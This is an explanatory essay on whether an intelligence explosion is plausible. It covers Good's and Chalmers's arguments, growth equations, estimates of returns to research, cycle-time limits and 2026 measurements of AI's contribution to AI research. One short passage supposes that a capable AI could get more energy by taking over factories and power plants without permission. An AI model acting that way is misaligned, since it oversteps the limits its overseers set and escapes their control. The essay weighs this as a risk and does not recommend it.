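# Whether a Technological Singularity Is Plausible, and How Far Limits on Electricity and Hardware Bound Its Danger

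## What a technological singularity is and the argument for one

A technological singularity is a hypothesised event in which machine intelligence drives technical change too fast for people to predict or control. The usual argument for one describes a feedback loop. People build an AI system that is good at AI research, and it helps them build a better one, which does more of the research. After enough rounds, human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress. The idea is about seventy years old. Some heads of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had begun, but this claim is hard to assess without first settling on a definition, because the term's main users have meant different things by it.

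### Where the idea comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance because its value goes to infinity. The earliest known use of the word for technology is secondhand. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever-accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The remark is a single sentence in a long memoir and doesn't mention thinking machines.

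The argument based on intelligent machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he predicted an "intelligence explosion" once somebody built a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. He thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century.

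Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the word "singularity" into wide use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared people with animals. He argued that people can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection tests them on living creatures, and that a greater intelligence would create a similar gap between itself and people. He therefore called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

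Vinge, one of the idea's chief advocates, based those dates largely on the trend in computer hardware, but he also gave an early version of the hardware objection. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work it depends on, leaving very powerful computers but no singularity.

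In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead extrapolated exponential trends in computing and other technologies to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted such views into three schools. Accelerating change is roughly Kurzweil's position, the event horizon is Vinge's, and the intelligence explosion is Good's. The first two conflict, because the strong form of accelerating change holds that technology follows smooth, predictable curves, whereas Vinge held that forecasting fails. Good's claim requires neither. Human engineers kept computing power doubling for decades, which is evidence for Kurzweil's curves but almost no evidence that machines designing better machines will cause an intelligence explosion.

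In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sorts the meanings of the term differently, by strength. The loose sense is rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences, and the strict sense is speed and intelligence going to infinity. The core sense lies between them and means Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not it goes to infinity. Most of what is worth arguing about concerns the core sense, since the loose sense is easy to satisfy and physics rules out the strict one.

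### Good's argument, step by step

Good made his case in a few sentences, which come apart into these steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
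5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

If somebody builds such a machine, the first three steps follow almost from the definition. The word "unquestionably" is harder to justify, because a machine's ability to design a better one doesn't settle how much better the successor will be, how long it will take to arrive, or how many chips and how much electricity it will need. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) single out the same word in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their models, the explosion may not follow if good ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input holds up the cycle of self-improvement.

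Chalmers gives a numerical example of how it could fail. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, so step 3 holds, but the gains shrink so quickly that intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

Chalmers also restated the argument to make its weak point easier to see. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise is qualified by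 "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, resource shortages, and people or machines choosing not to continue or preventing others from continuing.

The third premise is the same as Good's step 4. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis need not hold indefinitely. A hundred generations of systems might be enough, if the increases add up to superintelligence.

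Chalmers lists the ways in which this could break down, and they imply three conditions for it to work. Each gain in intelligence must enable at least one more, so people must already be intelligent enough to build something more intelligent than themselves. The difficulty of making further gains must not rise faster than the ability to make them. The laws of physics must also allow intelligence above the human level.

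The last condition looks the safest, since it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had recently stopped just short of the upper limit. The second looks the weakest, and Chalmers himself calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that modest differences in ability between people produce large differences in what they design, as when Alan Turing came up with the computer, which the average person could not match. This reply seems weak because it compares two people at one moment, while the worry is about a problem that gets harder every time somebody makes progress on it.

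Chalmers's argument also works if "intelligence" is replaced with programming skill, provided that systems that program better can build systems that program better still. This matters for what an explosion could do in the world, because other abilities, such as doing science or waging war, would grow explosively only to the extent that they improve along with programming skill, or at least with the skill of building systems that have them. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities would improve in this way to make the result interesting, but the extent is still an open question, as he acknowledges.

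### Four shapes of growth

"Explosion" can describe several different curves. In the table each quantity starts at 1.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Faster than exponential | multiplies by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |
| Infinite in finite time | 5 ÷ (5 − year) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | infinite |
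| S-shaped | almost doubles at first, with a ceiling at 20 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 |

The third curve is a finite-time singularity, the mathematical case in which a growing quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The curve is the slowest of the four for most of the period, then reaches 50 a tenth of a year before that date and 500 a hundredth of a year before it.

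Chalmers quotes a version of this argument from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. In it, computing speed doubles after every two years of research work. Once the researchers are programs, they work faster on faster computers, so the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, and an infinite number of them fit into four years. No physical quantity can double infinitely many times. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process, but replies that it might stop far above human ability.

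Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI), points out that growth can follow the second curve, rising faster than exponentially without becoming infinite in a finite time. The outcome depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once round the feedback loop. Growth follows the third curve, to infinity, only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training a new model always takes at least some weeks, the second curve is still possible but the third is not. Ord therefore finds the infinite case harder to reach than recent economic modelling suggests. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in the models he reviewed, which is compatible with Ord's finding because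 radical growth need not be infinite.

This difference is easy to miss because writers define "intelligence explosion" differently. Most use it for a period of very fast AI progress caused by AI's own contribution to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the case where capabilities reach infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. The second curve could count as self-sustaining acceleration but never as an intelligence explosion in this strict sense. Someone who denies that a strict intelligence explosion will happen can therefore still accept that AI progress could keep speeding up without more outside inputs.

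People usually have an S-shaped curve in mind when they say that nothing grows for ever. For its first two years, this curve is hard to tell from the exponential. With a ceiling at 20 million instead of 20, it would track the exponential for more than a decade. *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) places a singularity at the curve's inflexion point, the historically brief passage from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one. A ceiling guarantees that growth is finite, but does not make it slow or safe.

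### The parts of the loop

Economists measure how strongly one thing drives another by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The elasticity of Y with respect to X is ∂ log Y / ∂ log X, which equals a if Y = Xᵃ. If the elasticity of research output with respect to the number of researchers is 0.5, then 1% more researchers yield about 0.5% more output, and doubling the staff raises output by only about 41%. Whether AI progress speeds up by itself or fades depends on the combined elasticities of all the steps in the feedback loop between AI and research.

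One quantity in the loop is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. (Compute is the computation available for any of the uses below.) If better methods let a laboratory reach the same capability with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, algorithmic progress had cut the compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, or roughly two and a half times a year. They caution that a fuller measure would also count what models can do on practical tasks and allow for gains that depend on the scale of training.

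Compute has three uses. Training compute produces new models. Experimental compute tests ideas for better models, many of which fail. Inference compute runs finished models, including any that do research. All three use the same kinds of machines, so a laboratory that runs more AI researchers may have less compute left for the experiments those researchers propose. A shortage of any one could slow the loop, even if the other two are plentiful.

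AI progress could feed back on itself through three loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and data, which make better AI on the same chips. In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips, which run better AI. In the production loop, AI and robots build more chips, power plants and robots, which run more AI. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, which uses nearly the same categories, predicts that the software loop will become automatic first. The software loop has the shortest delay, which is the time it takes to train a new model. The production loop probably comes last, because each round requires building new factories.

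The order matters because only the software loop can run without new hardware. Forethought argues that if this loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, it might still accelerate when combined with chip design, and that if the two together are still too weak, adding chip production might be enough.

The resource argument is that all these loops run on electricity and hardware, which are finite and slow to expand, so self-improvement must eventually level off, as most feedback loops in nature do when energy runs short. On this view, the danger also levels off unless people give AI control of the industries that supply its chips and power.

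The reply, part of which Chalmers gave in 2010, is that foreseeable energy supplies would support many generations of AI improvement, and that AI more capable than people would probably find ways to get more energy, perhaps by directing factories and power plants with or without permission. AI might also do great harm even if the energy limit does not rise.

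## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Self-improvement could level off long before electricity or chips run short. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, progress could slow even as AI researchers keep getting better. In a simple equation from economics that models both effects, progress fades on one side of a threshold and speeds up by itself on the other.

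### The growth equation

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = c × A^E

Here dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment, c sets the speed at the start, and A^E is A raised to the power E. The exponent E is the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A. Everything outside the loop stays fixed, including the number of human researchers and the stock of chips. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

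(dA/dt) ÷ A = c × A^(E − 1)

If E is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If E is exactly 1, the growth rate stays at c and growth is exponential. If E is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, which is the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues define.

E is the sum of the strengths of all the paths by which better algorithms affect the search for the next ones, and the strength of each path is the product of the elasticities along it. The simplest model of AI research in Cunningham and colleagues has two paths. One leads directly from old algorithms to new ones, and it is weak or even negative if the easy discoveries have already been made. The other leads through AI, because better algorithms make more capable AI, which does more research.

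Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct path has a strength of 0.3, that a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and that a 1% gain in capability makes AI find improvements 0.5% faster. Then E = 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, and progress fades. If a 1% gain in capability made AI find improvements 1% faster, E would rise above the threshold to 1.1, and progress would speed up without a new kind of machine.

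The table shows A over time, starting at 1, with c equal to ln 3 (about 1.1) per year. If that growth rate stayed constant, A would triple every year.

| Years | E = 0.5 | E = 1 | E = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 3 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 32 |
| 1.8 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 7,900 |
| 1.82 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

The three cases are hard to tell apart for the first six months. Self-improvement continues even when it fades. With E at 0.5, A still reaches about 42 after ten years, compared with 59,049 under exponential growth.

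The infinite entry comes from adding up the time that each small gain in A takes. When E is 1.5, later gains take so little time that all of them together take only 2 ÷ ln 3 years. In the last week or so, A would have to rise from 7,900 to infinity, and no laboratory could train even one new model in that time. Ord, in the Forethought paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, compares such results to singularities in physics, which physicists often treat as signs of where a model must break down. The equation here leaves out at least two things. It keeps E at 1.5 however much researchers have already discovered, and it lets each discovery speed up research at once, with no delay for training.

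It also measures only efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency could accelerate while capabilities don't, for instance if there is a hard ceiling on what models can do. Ord doubts that current methods would succeed, even with unlimited computation, at tasks that have no clean procedure for rating answers.

### Diminishing returns

In the 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that as scientists understand a natural system such as the brain more deeply, each further step takes more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the "complexity brake". It is a reason to expect progress to get harder, but it doesn't show how much harder, and the threshold between self-improvement speeding up and fading depends on that amount.

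A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 makes the amount explicit:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the quantity of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes the growth rate fall.

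AI changes this because its labour force isn't fixed. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently AI uses them, so doubling A doubles L. Putting this into Jones's equation gives E = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means that the growing workforce more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research and write as r, therefore also has a threshold of 1. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

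- If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles.
- If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. The whole infinite series then fits into 8 months.

The dividing line is a doubling that needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to r = 1.

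The best-known estimate for the whole economy is far below that line. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, puts r at about 0.32 for the United States. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by 5.2% a year, while productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by only 1.4%. At r = 0.32, each doubling takes almost nine times as much research as the one before. If AI research were like this, a workforce that only doubled each time would soon fall behind.

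Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested how well the data support that figure. Research effort and productivity rose together so steadily (their correlation was 0.974) that the 67 yearly observations give only about as much information for telling λ and β apart as three independent ones would. Their tests could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, had no effect on productivity. Few people would believe that research doesn't matter, so the measure, which divides spending on intellectual property by the wages of graduates, probably does a poor job of capturing the research that raises productivity. The estimate still stands for anyone with independent reasons to trust the measure, but it gives little guidance on AI software, which is a much narrower field.

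Chess is a closer comparison, and the computer scientist Edward Felten used it to argue against Good in a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A chess player with an Elo rating 100 points above an opponent's should win about 64% of the time. For more than 30 years the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence would produce only linear gains in its skill as a designer. Felten models this with a rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence after time T then grows like T × log T, barely faster than a straight line, and E would fall towards zero as intelligence rose.

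But whether the line is straight depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Each gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so the same history is linear in Elo and exponential in strength. Ord finds it unclear which description is better. Felten's graph therefore can't establish that returns to intelligence are logarithmic, though it does show that fast growth in an input guarantees little about the output. The graph also contains no feedback loop to measure, because a stronger chess program doesn't write better chess programs. A better test is how much extra research it takes to improve a piece of software.

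### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software. In the table below, SAT solvers are programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and the researchers measured how little data it needs.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
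|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error of 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges are 90% intervals, except the one for chess. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1.

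The chess figure has by far the best data. It comes from Stockfish, a free chess program with a public record of 255 measured improvements between 2013 and 2024 and of the tests its developers ran each day. Here the data do suggest that more research effort produces faster progress. The estimate is slightly below the threshold, which is consistent with Felten's view, but the gap is too small to be statistically significant. Effort may also have risen because progress looked promising, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for that.

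For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for the average speed of progress and a count of the authors publishing on the subject. With so little data, the results depend heavily on the statistical assumptions. The SAT figure is the only one clearly above 1, but it has the weakest evidence behind it. They derived it by combining the traditional two-year doubling of computing power with a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

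The simplest method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, can also be badly wrong. For Stockfish it gives 55% ÷ 23%, or about 2.4, roughly three times the more careful estimate.

Eth and Davidson revise these numbers. They suggest r could be up to twice as high after counting techniques that improve a model after its main training or make it run faster, and perhaps twice as high again after counting new capabilities as well as savings in computation. Their best guess is then about 1 to 4. They lower it to about 0.5 to 2 because past software research had a growing supply of chips for its experiments, which a loop on a fixed stock of chips would lack. The doublings are judgements rather than measurements. Much of the evidence also concerns the efficiency of training a model, whereas the toy model depends on the efficiency of running one.

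If r is between 0.5 and 2, progress could either speed up or fade. Suppose the first doubling after full automation of AI research takes a month. At r = 2, the next four take about 21, 15, 11 and 7.5 days. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Eth and Davidson also work through r = 0.7, where each takes about 35% longer. Although that is below the threshold for acceleration, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with the current yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

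### Where the curve bends

The value of r may also fall over time. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig object in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that technologies so far have followed S-shaped curves, and the forecaster Theodore Modis has long argued that Kurzweil's exponentials are the early parts of such curves. They are very probably right about the shape. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero on a fixed stock of chips, because at some point no amount of research would improve the software.

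The shape says little about the speed. Take the earlier example with E = 1.5 and add a ceiling at 1,000, so that growth slows as A gets close to it:

dA/dt = c × A^1.5 × (1 − A/1,000)

A is halfway to the ceiling after 1.79 years and 99% of the way after 1.93. Exponential growth from the same start would have multiplied A by only about eight in that time. Although this curve is S-shaped and levels off at a finite ceiling, it still includes almost everything people mean by an explosion.

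How high the ceiling is therefore matters more than whether it exists. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect it just above the first systems that can automate AI research. They doubt that human intelligence is close to any upper limit. They also expect that training such systems will take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for better methods. This is a reasonable argument that some room exists, but it doesn't show that the better methods can be found in practice. Ord lists ceilings that could apply far below any physical limit, such as the best that neural networks can do or the shortage of training data on some subjects.

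Progress could also slow because AI helps with only part of the work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The paper responds to a common observation that AI now contributes to frontier research but makes only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If so, the path through AI would weaken as those improvements ran out, and E would fall.

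In a 2026 research note for METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* give several reasons why an acceleration could fade. Data, computation or experiments could run short, or AI could become good at improving algorithms without becoming good at the rest of AI research. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

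### How long each cycle takes

The growth equation also leaves out the time it takes to produce each new generation of AI. It assumes that A rises smoothly and that every gain feeds back immediately. In practice, a laboratory trains a model, uses it for research, and then trains the next one, so A moves in steps. Ord finds that growth can then become infinite only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Each step adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity by a definite date would take infinitely many steps before that date.

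The total length of the cycles must therefore be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Yudkowsky's 1996 example meets it because all the doublings fit into four years. Cycles of a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on fail it. They also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many finish by any given date. The gains must also add up to more than any fixed amount, which is a much weaker requirement.

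Two of Ord's examples show that the timing of the cycles matters much more than the size of the gains. In the first, the nth cycle lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, so A goes from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and is soon too large to write out, but it never reaches infinity. In the second, the nth cycle lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity in about a century.

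It is doubtful that generation times could shrink like this. Eth and Davidson argue that training need not slow the loop, because a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the next run could take a third of the time and still produce a model with ten times as much effective training. They suggest that if each run were shorter than the last, training times could eventually approach zero. Ord instead expects generation times to have a lower limit. A new way of printing chips takes decades to develop, and a better way of training models takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes it a good researcher, so those quick gains would soon run out.

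Ord's argument seems stronger for the infinite case, but it offers little reassurance about speed. If the minimum cycle length were one month and each cycle doubled A, A would still grow 4,096-fold in a year. Ord thinks progress could plausibly go through four phases: exponential growth at the pace of human research, faster-than-exponential growth as AI shortens the cycle, exponential growth again at a machine's pace, and finally a plateau. Growth rates that climb from 10% a month to 20% and then 30% would fit the second phase and would not be a sign that a singularity was coming. Progress could also be dangerous without any change in the curve's shape. If AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

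### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts difficulty and delay into one model. Its central quantity works like the reproduction number of a disease, which says how many people each patient infects:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here, *a* is how strongly a small gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the share of this benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they shrink. In the simple case where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and nothing is lost between systems, *R* equals the ratio *r* in the software estimates.

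More money, staff or chips would speed up progress in this model without necessarily changing R. They also can't make the amplification arbitrarily fast, because an improvement has to wait for the next system before it can help to produce another. However fast the research goes, a small lead grows at a rate of at most

ln R ÷ τ

where τ (tau) is the length of the cycle. With R = 1.5 and a cycle of half a year, the limit is 0.81 a year, which means that a lead doubles about every 10 months at the fastest. A lead of 2%, for example, would become about 4%. The approach to this limit is gradual. If research is slow enough for a lead to double every 28 months, making it ten times as fast shortens the doubling to about 12 months, and no further increase can bring it below 10. Halving the cycle would bring the limit itself down to about 5 months.

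The value of 1.5 is only an illustration, and R would not stay constant. Burtsev considers a research paradigm with a limit, where progress gets harder in inverse proportion to the distance left. If R starts at 1.5 and the strength of the feedback doesn't change, R falls to 1 when AI has covered a third of the starting distance to the limit. Capability keeps rising after this point, but small leads no longer grow. Burtsev doesn't treat the limit as final, because a new architecture or scientific advance could move it outwards and restart the process.

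The model also allows for laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose that each of two similar laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Each would be below the threshold of 1 alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, because each laboratory's improvements also lead to improvements at the other. A company that measures only the effect of its own improvements on itself could conclude that it was safely below 1 while the industry was above it.

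The speed of progress is not good evidence of whether R exceeds 1, because heavy spending can produce fast progress with R below 1, and amplification just above the threshold starts too slowly to see. Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark score can't show which side of the threshold R is on, and that researchers need to estimate both the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty over several cycles. Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough estimate of this kind for 2026 and place the loop below the threshold, though strengthening. Ord cautions that although an elasticity above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, whether growth would reach infinity in finite time depends on the whole future course of the curve, which no measurement over a short stretch can reveal.

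## How strong the feedback loop is in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing a large share of the work at the companies that build it. The best available estimate, published by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026, is that this still fell short of self-sustaining acceleration. The estimate depends on three numbers, one of which nobody has properly measured.

### The three numbers

An improvement goes round the software loop in three steps. Better AI adds to the research effort, meaning the combined work of people, AI researchers and experiments. More effort produces more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. Each step has an elasticity, and AI progress speeds up by itself if the three multiply to more than 1:

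return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

This is the condition E > 1 in another form, and the return to research is the r in the software estimates. It is enough to check whether r exceeds 1 only if AI does all the research, because the other two numbers then multiply to 1. In 2026 laboratories, people still choose the problems and experiments still need chips, so all three numbers matter.

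Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if progress is steady. In Jones's equation, efficiency grows at a constant rate only when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's gives λ/β, or r. They use estimates from earlier studies that efficiency triples every year, and that the staff of the leading laboratories and the world's AI computing capacity each roughly triple every year. The return is then ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

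Estimating how capability responds to better algorithms requires a scale for capability. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. No single test can cover several years of progress, because old models score near zero on a test hard enough for new ones. Epoch therefore estimates test difficulty and model capability together, which puts models that took different tests on the same scale. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

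Among past models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, or 6.5 points each time it grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as doubling training compute, so they use the same 6.5-point figure for algorithms.

For the response of research effort to capability they have almost no evidence, so they work out how large it would have to be:

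1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. With a return of 1, 15% more effort eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient, which is worth about one more point, so the next round starts with the same gain. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. On these numbers, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

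### The estimate for 2026

To see how close AI has come, Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer stretch of progress. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and a METR experiment found that it slowed experienced programmers down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude multiplied their output by four. If that gain came evenly over the 16 points, each point was worth

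ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9%, which is well below 15%.

The three numbers then multiply to about 0.56. An outside improvement worth one ECI point, such as a larger training run, would eventually add another 0.56 points through the loop, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. So a loop too weak to sustain an acceleration could still more than double the effect of other sources of progress.

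### How far to trust it

The fourfold figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports a March poll of 130 people from the company's research teams. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with a model called Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has found that developers can overestimate such gains.

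In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. In a separate review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, judging that the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

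Even if the fourfold gain is real, research as a whole would gain less, because the figure covers only the work that people do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, quadrupling its output multiplies the total by about 1.6, or 3% per point. The calculation also combines a poll about Mythos Preview with the score of Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.8, the uplift per point would be smaller.

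All but the last of these corrections clearly lower the estimate. But the estimate may be too low for the most recent points, because the 9% is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first 12 points doubled output and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would be worth ln 2 ÷ 4, or about 17%, which is above the threshold. Even two polls a year apart could not rule this out, and the estimate rests on one poll and an assumed starting point.

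The threshold is uncertain too, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table uses four estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research effort tripling every year in each case.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (initial training of the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
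| 3 times (initial training) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, an uplift of 9% per point would be enough. But for the chess program Stockfish, dividing one growth rate by another gave a return about three times as high as the more careful estimate. If this method overstated the return for AI by as much, the threshold would be about 45% instead of 15%.

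Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the missing number without a poll. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. Older data suggest that one ECI point is equivalent to running about 15% to 30% more AI researchers. At 30%, a laboratory would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, since 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. At 15%, it would need to spend the whole budget. No laboratory publishes this share, and the figures behind the 15% to 30% range come from a 2023 report, so this method is no more reliable than the poll. Companies could, however, supply the share from their accounts.

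Two of the nine economists, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration is stronger evidence that the feedback loop was too weak on average between early 2025 and mid-2026 than that it was still too weak at the end of that period.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies have better data than outsiders and have published some of it. The published figures are all self-reported, and most measure how much work AI does, but acceleration depends on how much faster research goes when AI improves.

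Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is a conservative count, because it includes only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, the tracing has gaps, and other software generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures speed, since a team could have Claude write most of its code and still wait just as long for experiments to finish.

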